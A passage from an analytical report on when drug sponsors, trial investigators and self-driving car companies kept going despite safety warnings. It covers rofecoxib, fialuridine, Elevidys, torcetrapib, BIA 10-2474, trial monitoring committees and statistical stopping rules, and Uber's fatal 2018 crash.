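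The comparison with placebo finally came from APPROVe, a Merck trial of whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. It enrolled 2,587 people, according to its final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008). Forty-six people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* gives the rates as 1.5 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years and reports that the difference took 18 months to become significant. The trial's outside safety monitors recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004. Karha and Topol (2004), in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*, called this the largest prescription drug withdrawal in history.

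At those rates, rofecoxib caused one extra event for about every 139 people who took it for a year. Few doctors would notice an increase that small in their own patients, but among 100,000 similar users it would mean about 720 extra events a year.

### When Merck could have known

Merck argued that it had no good evidence against rofecoxib until the APPROVe trial. According to Medical Xpress (2009), its chief executive told a Senate committee in November 2004 that all the earlier randomized trials combined had shown no difference in confirmed heart events between rofecoxib and placebo. Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled Merck's 30 placebo-controlled trials, which covered 20,152 people. They found that 21 of the trials were complete by December 2000, and that people on rofecoxib in those trials had died or suffered a clotting event at 2.18 times the rate of people on placebo, HealthDay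 reports. Naproxen can't explain that difference, because the comparison group took placebo.

The two sides disagreed partly about which events to count. Merck's chief executive referred to confirmed heart events, while Ross and colleagues counted every clotting event the trial doctors reported, plus deaths from any cause. The broader count includes some events unrelated to the drug, but it is more likely to detect a danger in small trials. Both sides had a stake in the outcome. MDedge reports that Merck called the methods flawed, and that all the study's authors were or had been consultants to people suing the company.

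The criticism that an analyst can use hindsight to choose the outcome most likely to show harm is weaker here than usual. The VIGOR trial had already indicated a possible heart risk by 2000, so Merck did not need hindsight to know which events to look for in its other trials.

Ordinary prescribing records would have taken longer to reveal the risk. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* compares current and past users of the drug in Britain. After two years on the market, current users' cardiovascular risk was an estimated 48% higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5% lower to 132% higher. After three years, the estimate was 46% higher, and the interval had narrowed to between 18% and 81%. Someone waiting for statistical significance would therefore have accepted the estimate a year later, although it had barely changed.

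The evidence in 2000 justified an urgent placebo-controlled trial focused on heart attacks and, in the meantime, less promotion to people who could safely take an older painkiller. It did not clearly require Merck to withdraw the drug, since people with a high risk of stomach bleeding might still have been better off taking it. Merck could have run the trial and reduced promotion without accepting that its naproxen explanation was wrong. In *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom (2004) similarly said that regulators needed a process for following up suspicions of serious harm.

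Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* takes a harsher view, drawing on 20 million pages of company documents to argue that self-regulation can break down when large profits are at stake. Such documents are the best place to look for the private doubts that would distinguish concealment from sincere misjudgment, but a reader can find support in so many pages for almost any account of what "Merck" believed.

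### Fialuridine: each death had another explanation

Fialuridine was an experimental treatment for hepatitis B, a viral infection that can destroy the liver. In June 1993, it caused liver failure in a trial at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and five of the 15 patients died. Two others survived after liver transplants. People had died after earlier trials as well, and investigators had looked into most of those deaths. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) gives the sequence:

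| Trial | Who took the drug | What happened | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | 12 people with HIV, who took a related drug that the body turns into fialuridine | Four died within six months, one of liver failure | HIV, or reactions to other drugs |
| 1990–92 | 43 people, most with both HIV and hepatitis B, for two weeks, with a second course for four of them | Three of the four who had a second course died, two of liver failure and one of pancreatitis | Existing liver disease, or other drugs |
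| 1992 | 24 people with hepatitis B but not HIV, for four weeks | One died of liver failure | Uncertain, but the long delay counted against fialuridine |
| March–April 1993 | 16 healthy volunteers, in small single doses | Liver enzymes rose in two | No symptoms, and a tiny dose |

The death after the 1992 trial was the strangest. Patient 4D, a 59-year-old man, fell ill about two months after his last dose and had his gallbladder removed, although surgeons found no stones. His liver then failed, though his liver enzymes stayed normal. A liver biopsy taken during the operation had shown little fat, but the autopsy showed a great deal. Because the damage seemed to have come after the surgery, the investigators suspected the anesthetic or another of his many treatments. They discussed the death with NIH colleagues, the sponsor, pathologists and the FDA before going further.

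When the last trial began in March 1993, the investigators knew of eight deaths among people from the earlier trials, according to the Institute of Medicine. Four had involved the liver or pancreas. They did not learn until July about one of the three deaths that followed a second course of treatment.

The investigators also had a reason to see rising liver enzymes as a good sign. These enzymes leak into the blood when liver cells die, so a rise usually means damage. But in hepatitis B, it can also mean that the immune system is destroying infected cells and clearing the virus. In the 1992 trial, eight of the nine patients whose blood became free of viral DNA had such a "flare". After an intense discussion with the companies and the FDA, the investigators left liver enzymes out of the rules for cutting or stopping the dose, to avoid taking the drug away from patients who were getting better.

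For eight weeks, virus levels fell sharply and the side effects were mild. In early June, the patients' nausea and cramps worsened, and by the middle of the month three were no longer taking the drug. One of them went into hospital on June 25 with liver failure and acid building up in his blood. The investigators recognized the pattern from patient 4D and halted the trial the next day, but six more patients became severely ill even though they had stopped taking the drug.

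### Two readings of the same record

An FDA task force reported in November 1993 that about 30% of the 79 patients in the first three trials had at least a threefold rise in a liver enzyme. It also identified 10 illnesses or deaths that might have been signs of liver or pancreas damage. The investigators and companies had judged each of the 10 separately and had not blamed the drug for any of them. The rules did not require anyone to add them up. The task force wanted sponsors to assume in future that the drug had caused every such event, and then try to disprove it. In May 1994 the FDA sent warning letters to four scientists and two companies. The Roanoke Times' *NIH, DRUG MAKER BROKE FDA RULES* (1994) lists accusations that they had failed to report side effects, kept patients on the drug too long and misled volunteers about its risks.

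Other inquiries largely cleared the investigators. An NIH panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). In 1995, the Institute of Medicine found no negligence and nothing to suggest that the tragedy had been preventable. The Los Angeles Times' *Deaths in Drug Test Called Unavoidable* (1995) quotes the institute's committee chairman, Morton Swartz, as saying the researchers "did everything they could" to protect the patients.

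The task force and the Institute of Medicine were partly answering different questions. The task force asked how the rules should change and said it was not deciding whether anyone should have predicted the deaths. The Institute of Medicine asked whether the investigators had acted reasonably on what they knew. The rules could need changing even if nobody had broken them or applied them poorly.

The Institute of Medicine had the better argument about liver enzymes. Enzymes had barely risen in the patients who died, so a stopping rule based on them might have ended the program, but only by mistaking another condition for the drug's toxicity. The enzyme rises that investigators are most often accused of ignoring were probably not a sign of that toxicity. The Institute also pointed out that the FDA's antiviral division had helped plan the trials and had accepted the investigators' interpretation.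 The office that wrote the warning letters had left that division out of its audit.

The earlier deaths are harder to dismiss. The Institute compared the number of deaths in each trial with the number expected without the drug, and found convincing evidence of harm only in the last trial. For the 1992 trial, it assumed that 2% to 4% of patients would die each year. At those rates, the chance of at least one death among 24 patients in six months would be between 21% and 38%. Patient 4D's death was therefore not statistically surprising, but the way he died made it suspicious.

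For patients with HIV, the highest death rate the Institute considered was 20% a year, or about 10% in six months. At that rate, the chance that at least three of the four people who had a second course would die within six months is about 0.4%. But the investigators knew of only two of those deaths, and the chance of at least two is about 5%. These patients may also have been sicker than average, since one of the two had four viral infections. If their six-month risk was 20%, the chance of at least two deaths is 18%.

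The four second-course patients were a relevant group beforehand, because 11 of the 15 patients in the last trial were also taking fialuridine for a second time, and would take it for much longer. Nobody looked at the second-course patients together, although the figures were a reason to do so. An unlucky group of four is easy to pick out afterwards, and the figures did not prove that the drug was dangerous.

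The sharpest dispute was over the healthy volunteers, whose enzyme rises could not have been hepatitis flares because they did not have hepatitis. Public Citizen (1993), a consumer group, accused the trial's sponsor, Eli Lilly, of covering up the hospitalization of one of them. It said the company did not report the case to the FDA until July 27, and should have stopped the NIH trial by early April, before three of the five patients who died had taken any fialuridine. The Institute replied that the two volunteers had no symptoms and had taken only 10 mg when their enzymes rose, compared with 100 mg to more than 1,000 mg for earlier patients. It said the man whom Public Citizen described as hospitalized had been encouraged to stay at the laboratory for tests. Even if the volunteers' results did not justify stopping the trial, the NIH team would have had a strong reason to want to know about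 them, because the case for ignoring enzyme rises depended on the patients having hepatitis.

Later research supports each side on a different point. In *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, Peltz and Glenn showed that mice with partly human livers develop the same toxicity, and cited evidence that human mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, take up the drug in a way that mouse mitochondria do not. This helps explain why the animal tests of the time missed the danger. But *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* reports that a re-evaluation of the earlier deaths suggested delayed fialuridine toxicity, which the Institute had considered unlikely in most of the cases it reviewed.

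The investigators could have reduced the harm by starting with fewer patients. They enrolled the first 10, whom they already knew, within a month, but the severe illness took more than two months to appear, and by then seven of the 10 had taken a dangerous amount. If they had started with three patients and waited 13 weeks before treating others, then at the same rate about two would have become severely ill, but everyone else would have waited three months for a promising drug. The Institute recommended considering this approach at the start of future long trials, although it doubted that any of its recommendations would have substantially changed the outcome of this one.

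But the Institute was right to worry about the task force's rule. In a trial of 40 people with a 10% to 20% yearly risk of death, two to four would be expected to die within six months even if the drug were harmless, and for each death the sponsor would have to show that the drug was not the cause. Both bodies supported the less drastic step of having sponsors report all adverse events together. That would have put the second-course deaths side by side without assuming their cause.

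### Elevidys: which patients the deaths were about

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that mostly affects boys, destroys muscle and is eventually fatal. Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a one-time treatment that costs about $3.2m. It uses a modified virus to deliver a gene for a shortened form of the muscle protein that patients lack. The FDA approved it in 2023 and widened its use in 2024, even though the largest trial had missed its main goal for improving movement.

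Early in 2025, two patients who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after taking Elevidys. In June, Sarepta stopped selling it for such patients but kept supplying it to those who could walk. A third death then became public, that of a 51-year-old with limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a related disease, who had taken an experimental Sarepta therapy. Global Genes' *Sarepta Pushes Back on FDA as Agency Reacts to Patient Deaths* (2025) reports that all three deaths appeared to result from liver failure and that the treatments used the same type of virus.

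On July 18, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. "The company refused to do so," the agency said in a statement quoted in pharmaphorum's *Sarepta resists as FDA seeks pause on Elevidys use*. WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) called the refusal highly unusual and noted that Sarepta's shares had been falling for weeks and the company had just laid off 500 people.

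Sarepta said its data showed "no new or changed safety signals" in patients who could walk (Myshko, 2025, *FDA Wants Elevidys Off the Market. Sarepta Said No*). It also pointed out that the third patient had received a different product, at a different dose and from a different manufacturing process (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, 2025, *ELEVIDYS Update*). The dispute was over whether deaths in one group of patients were evidence about the risk to another. Nobody seriously argued that the muscle disease had caused the liver failure.

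Both positions had some basis. Patients who can't walk are usually older and heavier, and because the dose depends on weight, they receive more of the virus, which could make the treatment more dangerous for them. But a third liver-related death after treatment with the same virus made it less likely that the first two were specific to Elevidys. Sarepta had also benefited from treating its products as similar. In June, the FDA had given it a "platform technology" designation, which can let a company reuse evidence from one product in developing others that share its technology. AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) reports that the FDA revoked the designation in July. The agency also put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold.

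Sarepta agreed to the FDA's request on July 21 and paused shipments at the end of the next day. The company said the pause would give it time to answer the FDA's questions and finish revising the safety label, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Sarepta reverses course, halts gene therapy shipments following FDA request* (2025). It announced no new medical finding, so pressure from the regulator is the most likely reason for the change.

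The argument for continued access is that waiting can harm patients. Duchenne destroys muscle that does not grow back, and under Sarepta's own restriction, a boy who stopped walking during a long pause would have lost his chance of treatment. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025) called the events unsettling for families and said the halt had understandably intensified their concerns, since it included boys covered by the drug's full approval. Families and doctors can also reasonably accept more risk for a fatal disease than for arthritis pain.

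It was unclear how much risk they were accepting. If 600 boys who could walk had taken Elevidys without a death, the 3/n rule described earlier would put the upper bound on the risk of death at 0.5%, or one in 200. A family might accept that for a treatment that preserved a boy's ability to walk for years, but the disappointing trial left that benefit uncertain. A short pause to examine the liver data did most patients little harm, while an indefinite one could have taken away some patients' only chance to receive the drug.

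On July 28, the FDA recommended that Sarepta end the pause in shipments for patients who could walk, after concluding that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment. In November 2025, the FDA added its most prominent type of warning to the label, for serious liver injury and liver failure, and limited approval to patients aged four and over who could walk. It also required Sarepta to study liver safety in about 200 more patients. The final restriction resembled the one Sarepta had adopted in June, but it was now part of the label.

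Elevidys was still on sale in 2026, but Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, describes declining sales and emerging competition. Michael Severino, Sarepta's new chief executive, did not make the original decisions about Elevidys, but the company still depends on it.

### Ambiguity, money and the power to stop

| | Rofecoxib | Fialuridine | Elevidys |
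|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for continuing | Naproxen might have protected the heart | Illness or other drugs might have caused the deaths | The deaths might not apply to patients who could walk |
| What could have tested it | A trial against placebo | Long treatment of a few patients first | Liver data from more patients who could walk |
| Money at stake | About $2.5bn a year in sales | No sales yet | The company's leading product |
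| Who could stop it | Merck at once, the FDA more slowly | The investigators, Lilly or the FDA | Sarepta at once, the FDA more slowly |
| What changed the decision | A trial against placebo | A second patient with the same rare illness | Pressure from the FDA |

The warnings about fialuridine were the most ambiguous, because the patients already had liver disease, which the drug also caused. Merck could have resolved the ambiguity in VIGOR's result with a well-chosen trial. The cause of the Elevidys deaths was the clearest, and the remaining uncertainty was which other patients were in danger.

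Money alone can't explain the three decisions. Fialuridine was earning nothing, and according to the Institute of Medicine, the NIH panel found that the investigators had driven the last trial and saw no sign of undue pressure from Lilly. Hope for a better treatment was enough to keep the program going. Sarepta had more at stake relative to its size than Merck, yet it paused within days of the FDA's request, while rofecoxib stayed on the market for four years after VIGOR. Merck may have had a stronger financial motive than the NIH investigators, but it also faced no public demand to stop comparable to the FDA's request to Sarepta.

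Several people had the authority to stop the fialuridine trials, but some lacked the evidence they needed to act. The NIH team did not have the volunteers' results or know of the third death after a second course. In the case of Elevidys, the FDA knew of all three deaths, but its quickest option was a request that the company could refuse.

The NIH investigators stopped fastest, ending their fialuridine trial within 12 hours of recognizing a second case. They had not attributed patient 4D's death to the drug, but they had told the new volunteers that it might have been responsible, and they knew exactly what another case would look like.

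## Stopping rules and independent monitoring in clinical trials

Merck withdrew rofecoxib after outside monitors recommended stopping the APPROVe trial. Many large trials have such a group, called a data monitoring committee or a data and safety monitoring board. It is a type of independent monitor, a person or board outside a program's line of command who sees its safety data and can recommend or order a halt. Advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed such committees in 1967. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guide for companies, justifies them on the grounds that people closely involved in a trial could not be expected to be fully objective about signs of trouble in it.

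### What the committee sees and what it can do

A trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, usually chooses the monitoring committee, sometimes together with the steering committee that runs the trial. The monitoring committee can have as few as three members, most of them physicians and at least one a statistician. Members should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor apart from their fee, and they should not be treating patients in the trial. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views about the drug, which is sensible given the experiments in which people who inherited a project they liked persisted as much as those who had chosen it. But the FDA concedes in its 2006 guidance, which the draft had not replaced by July 2026, that these committees are rarely if ever fully independent, because the sponsor picks and pays them.

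In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. The monitoring committee receives unblinded data, meaning results separated by treatment group. It sees benefits as well as side effects, because a serious risk may be acceptable if the drug saves lives. The sponsor normally sees only totals. If 100 people have died, its managers don't know whether the deaths split 50–50 or 65–35 between the groups, so they can't see a bad trend and rationalize it.

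The committee usually recommends continuing the trial unchanged. It can also recommend excluding patients at higher risk, lowering the dose, warning participants, or pausing or stopping the trial. The sponsor can reject the recommendation, and the FDA will rarely tell the sponsor what to decide. But the sponsor must investigate whether a safety recommendation involves anything it has to report to the FDA, and the ethics boards overseeing the trial can act on the recommendation themselves.

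### Why repeated looks need stricter limits

Suppose a drug has no effect on deaths and the two groups in a trial are the same size. Each death is equally likely to occur in either group. After 100 deaths, the gap between the groups will typically be about 10, the square root of 100. Statisticians compare the actual gap with this typical one:

z = (deaths in one group − deaths in the other) / √(total deaths)

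A split of 60 to 40 gives a z of 2. If the committee looks once and counts any z beyond 1.96 in either direction as a real difference, it will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If it looks four times at equal intervals and stops as soon as z passes 1.96 in either direction, the false-alarm rate rises to about 13%. With 20 looks, it is about 25%.

The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming devised limits that keep the overall rate near 5% by demanding much stronger evidence early on. For four looks, the limit at look k is about 2.02 × √(4/k). This is what the two approaches require in a trial that ends after 200 deaths:

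| Look | Deaths so far | Split needed to pass 1.96 | O'Brien–Fleming limit | Split needed to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 32 to 18 | 4.05 | 40 to 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 to 40 | 2.86 | 65 to 35 |
| 3 | 150 | 88 to 62 | 2.34 | 90 to 60 |
| 4 | 200 | 114 to 86 | 2.02 | 115 to 85 |

In this example, the O'Brien–Fleming limits require a gap of 30 deaths at every look. A gap that large would be extraordinary after 50 deaths, but by the end the requirement is hardly stricter than the usual cut-off. The drawback is that it takes longer to show that an effective drug works, and patients in the comparison group go without it in the meantime.

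Committees treat the limits as guidelines. For instance, a committee might let a trial continue after the drug has passed the limit for benefit because a new side effect has made it unclear whether the drug's benefits outweigh its harms. But if the committee stops the trial for benefit before the drug reaches the limit, the 5% rate no longer holds.

### Why less evidence is enough to stop for harm

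Suppose the first look shows 34 deaths in one group and 16 in the other, a z-score of about 2.5. If the 16 deaths are in the drug group, the result is well short of the 4.05 limit and the trial should continue. If the 34 deaths are in the drug group, the committee may well recommend stopping. Doctors need strong proof of benefit before they give a new drug to thousands of people, but patients in a trial shouldn't have to keep taking a drug until the proof of harm is equally strong.

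Looser limits for harm produce more false alarms. If the committee stopped whenever z passed 1.96 in the harmful direction at any of four looks at the data, it would wrongly stop a harmless drug about 6% of the time. The FDA generally accepts weaker proof for harm, but notes that if the drug also seems to be working, the committee may need a more precise estimate of the harm before weighing it against the benefit.

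The case for different stopping limits is weaker when neither treatment is new. *TREC-SAVE*, a trial protocol, compares physical restraints with seclusion for violent psychiatric patients. It sets the same stopping guide in both directions, a difference of at least three standard deviations. Hospitals already used both methods, so stopping too late would have been harmful whichever was worse.

### Torcetrapib: stopped the same day

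Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, or "good" cholesterol, and hoped it would prevent heart attacks. CBS News put the development cost at around $800m. In the main trial, ILLUMINATE, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. At the end of November 2006, Pfizer said it hoped to apply for approval.

Two days later, early on December 2, the trial's monitors told Pfizer that 82 people had died on torcetrapib, compared with 51 in the other group. By 4 p.m., Pfizer had told the FDA that it would end the trial and the whole program, according to an FDA statement carried by Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2006). In Pfizer's announcement, the chairman of the steering committee said he and his colleagues were "very surprised", and noted that only the monitors had seen the unblinded safety data.

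The split gives a z of 2.7, which would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in a single look. The monitors were reviewing deaths every month, and a month earlier they had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop. They had not necessarily missed anything, because a few more deaths could have changed their advice. If the count had been 75 to 50 at that earlier review, for example, z would have been 2.2.

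But Pfizer had continued developing torcetrapib after an earlier warning. Phase 2 trials had shown that the drug raised blood pressure, which can cause heart attacks and strokes. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports that after a year in ILLUMINATE, systolic pressure had risen by an average of 5.4 mmHg on torcetrapib and 0.9 mmHg without it, a larger effect than in the earlier studies.

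The rise in blood pressure does not readily explain the deaths, so Pfizer might not have saved those patients by acting on it. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. The rise may still have been a symptom of the real problem. Torcetrapib also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and the investigators considered this a possible cause of the deaths.

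Before ILLUMINATE, it was reasonable to think that torcetrapib's improvement in cholesterol might outweigh a small rise in blood pressure. Finding out required counting heart attacks and deaths in a large trial, which Pfizer did before selling the drug. The FDA praised the company for this. The 31 excess deaths amount to one for about every 240 people on torcetrapib. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the median follow-up as 550 days. If a million similar patients had taken the drug for as long, about 4,000 more would have died, and their doctors would have had trouble noticing the increase, as with rofecoxib.

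Pfizer's speed is evidence that a large sunk cost need not delay a halt. But the company also had little basis for disputing the result. After VIGOR, Merck could say that naproxen had protected the comparison group, whereas in ILLUMINATE both groups took atorvastatin and differed only in whether they took torcetrapib. Pfizer's managers had also not spent months watching the gap between the groups widen and getting used to it.

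### How often sponsors follow the advice

No reliable count exists of how often sponsors override their monitors. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* cites earlier studies suggesting that trials report too little about what their committees do. In most cases that become public, the sponsor accepted the monitors' advice. For example, *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* describes a trial of a later drug that worked in the same way as torcetrapib. The monitors recommended stopping the trial early for lack of efficacy, when 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% on placebo had suffered a major cardiovascular event. If a sponsor rejects such advice, the trial continues, and the committee's discussion of the unblinded results normally stays confidential until the trial ends.

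Even a full count of how often sponsors follow committees' recommendations could mislead. Suppose committees issue 970 recommendations to continue and 30 to stop, and sponsors accept every recommendation to continue but only half of those to stop. The sponsors would have followed 98.5% of the advice despite rejecting half of the warnings. A useful study would count only recommendations that the sponsor had a reason to resist.

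*Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 39.7% of the trials in its sample reported having a data monitoring committee. The figure was 45.9% among trials that ended early and 37.9% among those that finished. Committees may have caused some of the early endings, but sponsors are also more likely to appoint them for large trials and serious diseases. Trials can also end early because they run out of money or volunteers.

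Sponsors can make it easier to detect when a trial's leaders reject the monitors' advice. The protocol *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, for a cancer trial, leaves the final decision to the steering committee but requires it to tell the ethics committee whenever it doesn't follow that advice. In another trial, *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the steering committee hears only whether the monitors recommend continuing, not the interim results. This keeps the committee from reinterpreting the data, but it would have to accept or reject a recommendation to stop without seeing the evidence. The FDA suggests giving the sponsor only the information it needs to make a reasonable decision.

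### The 3+3 rule

Monitoring committees are uncommon in the earliest trials, where there is often no comparison group and the investigators already know the results. Many early cancer trials instead use a stopping rule called "3+3" to decide whether to raise the dose. Three patients take a dose. If none has a serious reaction, the trial moves to the next dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial advances only if none of them has a serious reaction. If two or more patients have serious reactions at the same dose, the trial doesn't advance.

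Suppose the true rate of serious reactions at some dose is 30%. The chance that none of the first three patients reacts is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The chance that exactly one reacts is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 44.1%, and the chance that the next three are then all free of reactions is again 34.3%. The chance of advancing is therefore

0.343 + (0.441 × 0.343) = 0.494

So the trial will move to a higher dose about 49% of the time, even though nearly a third of patients would have a serious reaction at the current one. The same calculation for other rates gives:

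| True rate of serious reactions | Chance of advancing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The next dose gives the trial another chance to stop. If its reaction rate is 40%, the chance of advancing past both doses is only about 15%, but more patients will have been hurt by then. The rule can also stop a trial too early. *Safety of unconventional antibody-drug conjugate L-DOS47 in a phase I/II monotherapy study* describes a lung cancer trial that used 3+3 across 16 dose groups. If the true reaction rate were 5% at all 16 doses, a trial would still have about a one in three chance of stopping before it reached the highest dose.

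Larger groups reduce these errors. If a trial treated 12 patients at each dose and advanced after no more than two serious reactions, a dose that causes such reactions in 30% of patients would pass only 25% of the time, and one that causes them in 10% would pass 89% of the time. But this rule would expose at least twice as many patients to each dose. Some trials now use more flexible statistical rules. For example, *A phase 1/2 study of DS-1594 menin inhibitor in relapsed/refractory acute leukemias* uses a Bayesian optimal interval design, which compares the observed reaction rate with limits set around a target.

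A stopping rule based on observed reactions cannot account for those that appear after its observation period. In the last fialuridine trial, side effects were mild for the first eight weeks, so a 3+3 rule that counted reactions over four weeks would have let the trial proceed.

### BIA 10-2474: one more dose

In January 2016, the contractor Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial, on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France. On the evening of January 10, one of the six men taking 50 mg a day went into hospital after his fifth dose. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The trial stopped later that day, but four of the five also developed neurological symptoms. The first man died a week after entering hospital, as *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts.

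The sixth dose may not have caused the other men's injuries, since they had already taken five. There were also reasons to doubt that the drug was responsible. A healthy person can fall ill by coincidence, and researchers had already tested other drugs of this type in people, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*.

Even so, waiting was the better choice. Unlike patients with hepatitis or cancer, these men had nothing to gain medically from another dose. A delay of a day or two would not have harmed them, and it would have cost the company very little. Even a one in 20 chance that the drug was to blame would have justified the delay. A rule that nobody takes another dose until doctors know why a volunteer is in hospital would have put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to continue.

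After the death in Rennes, European regulators revised their guidelines for first trials in humans, effective February 2018. One common precaution is to treat two "sentinel" volunteers first, one with the drug and one with a placebo. *Safety, pharmacokinetics, and antimalarial activity* describes a malaria drug trial in which the sentinels at the highest dose had several temporary side effects, and the safety committee decided not to enroll the other six volunteers planned for that dose. *Randomised controlled phase I trial of a SARS‐CoV‐2 monoclonal antibody* describes a trial with the same arrangement of two people followed by six. Sentinels would have helped in Rennes only if the investigators had waited at least five days before treating anyone else.

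### What the method needs

A monitoring committee needs a defined outcome, a comparison group and an agreed threshold. Death is the easiest outcome to define. Heart attacks are harder, and Merck and its critics disagreed about which events to count in the rofecoxib trials. If they had agreed on a definition before the trials began, neither side could have accused the other of choosing a definition that favored its own position.

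When a trial has no comparison group, monitors have to guess how many people would have fallen ill without the treatment, as the Institute of Medicine had to do for fialuridine. Thresholds in AI developers' safety policies raise a similar problem when there is no record of how often a safe model's test results would cross them.

The threshold has to be precise as well as agreed. The cancer protocol that requires refusals to be reported also requires the monitors to stop the trial after the first 80 patients if the rate of major complications is at least "20% higher" in the experimental group. If 12 of 40 patients in the comparison group had major complications, a rate of 30%, the threshold could be 36% (reached at 15 of 40 patients) if the increase is relative, or 50% (20 patients) if it is absolute. Simonson and Staw's minimum targets would have the same weakness if a manager could wait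 until after the bad news to decide what the numbers meant.

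## Autonomous vehicle programs after repeated crashes and warnings

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads impose risks on people who never agreed to take part. No federal rule requires an independent monitor to protect those people, like the ones in many clinical trials. Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo all continued after warnings. Uber and Cruise later gave up their programs, while Tesla and Waymo are still expanding theirs.

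### Uber: one safeguard at a time

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car traveling at 39 mph killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

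The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if doing so would make the crash less severe but not prevent it.

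Uber relied on a human operator to step in. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

Uber had already removed two other safeguards. It disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency brakes during self-driving because the Volvo and Uber radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, those brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. In the fall of 2017, Uber also cut the operators in each car from two to one. A new tablet had made the second operator's note-taking easier, and the change let the company run more cars.

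Each decision had an engineering or operational reason, but together they left the operator as almost the only protection against a software error. She was also not an independent safeguard, because people monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, according to research cited by the NTSB. Uneventful trips that raised confidence in the software therefore also made the operator less likely to be watching the road.

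### What Uber knew before the crash

Uber's crash record was a weak warning. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, usually from behind, and a pedestrian vandalized the car in two. In the other two, one car hit a bent post in a bicycle lane, and another hit a parked car when its operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

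Other records were more directly related to what went wrong in Tempe. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber trained them for this, but the software could not anticipate jaywalkers. Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year, even though it seldom checked the video from inside the cars and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Using a phone while operating a car was a firing offense, but Uber fired nine of the 18 and retrained the rest, some of whom may have committed only minor violations. Because Uber found 18 cases with so few checks, it should have expected that there were many more.

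On March 13, five days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers, which The Information published in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that several backup drivers did not seem properly vetted or trained. Smart Cities Dive reports that he also described cars "hitting things every 15,000 miles", roughly a year's driving for an American motorist, and incidents that nobody had promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk.

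Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with Uber's official list. Damage nearly every other day would mean about 14 cases in February, while the list averages about two a month. The list covers only cars that were driving themselves, so people may have been driving in most of Miller's cases. If not, minor collisions were going unrecorded, and Uber's managers could not have known how often their cars hit things.

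Miller also proposed putting a second person back in each car, as Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports. Five days was too short to retrain everyone, but Uber could have parked some cars and put two operators in each of the others. Nobody can show that this would have saved the woman in Tempe, because the second operator's main job was taking notes. But a second operator would have had a good chance of noticing that the first operator was watching television.

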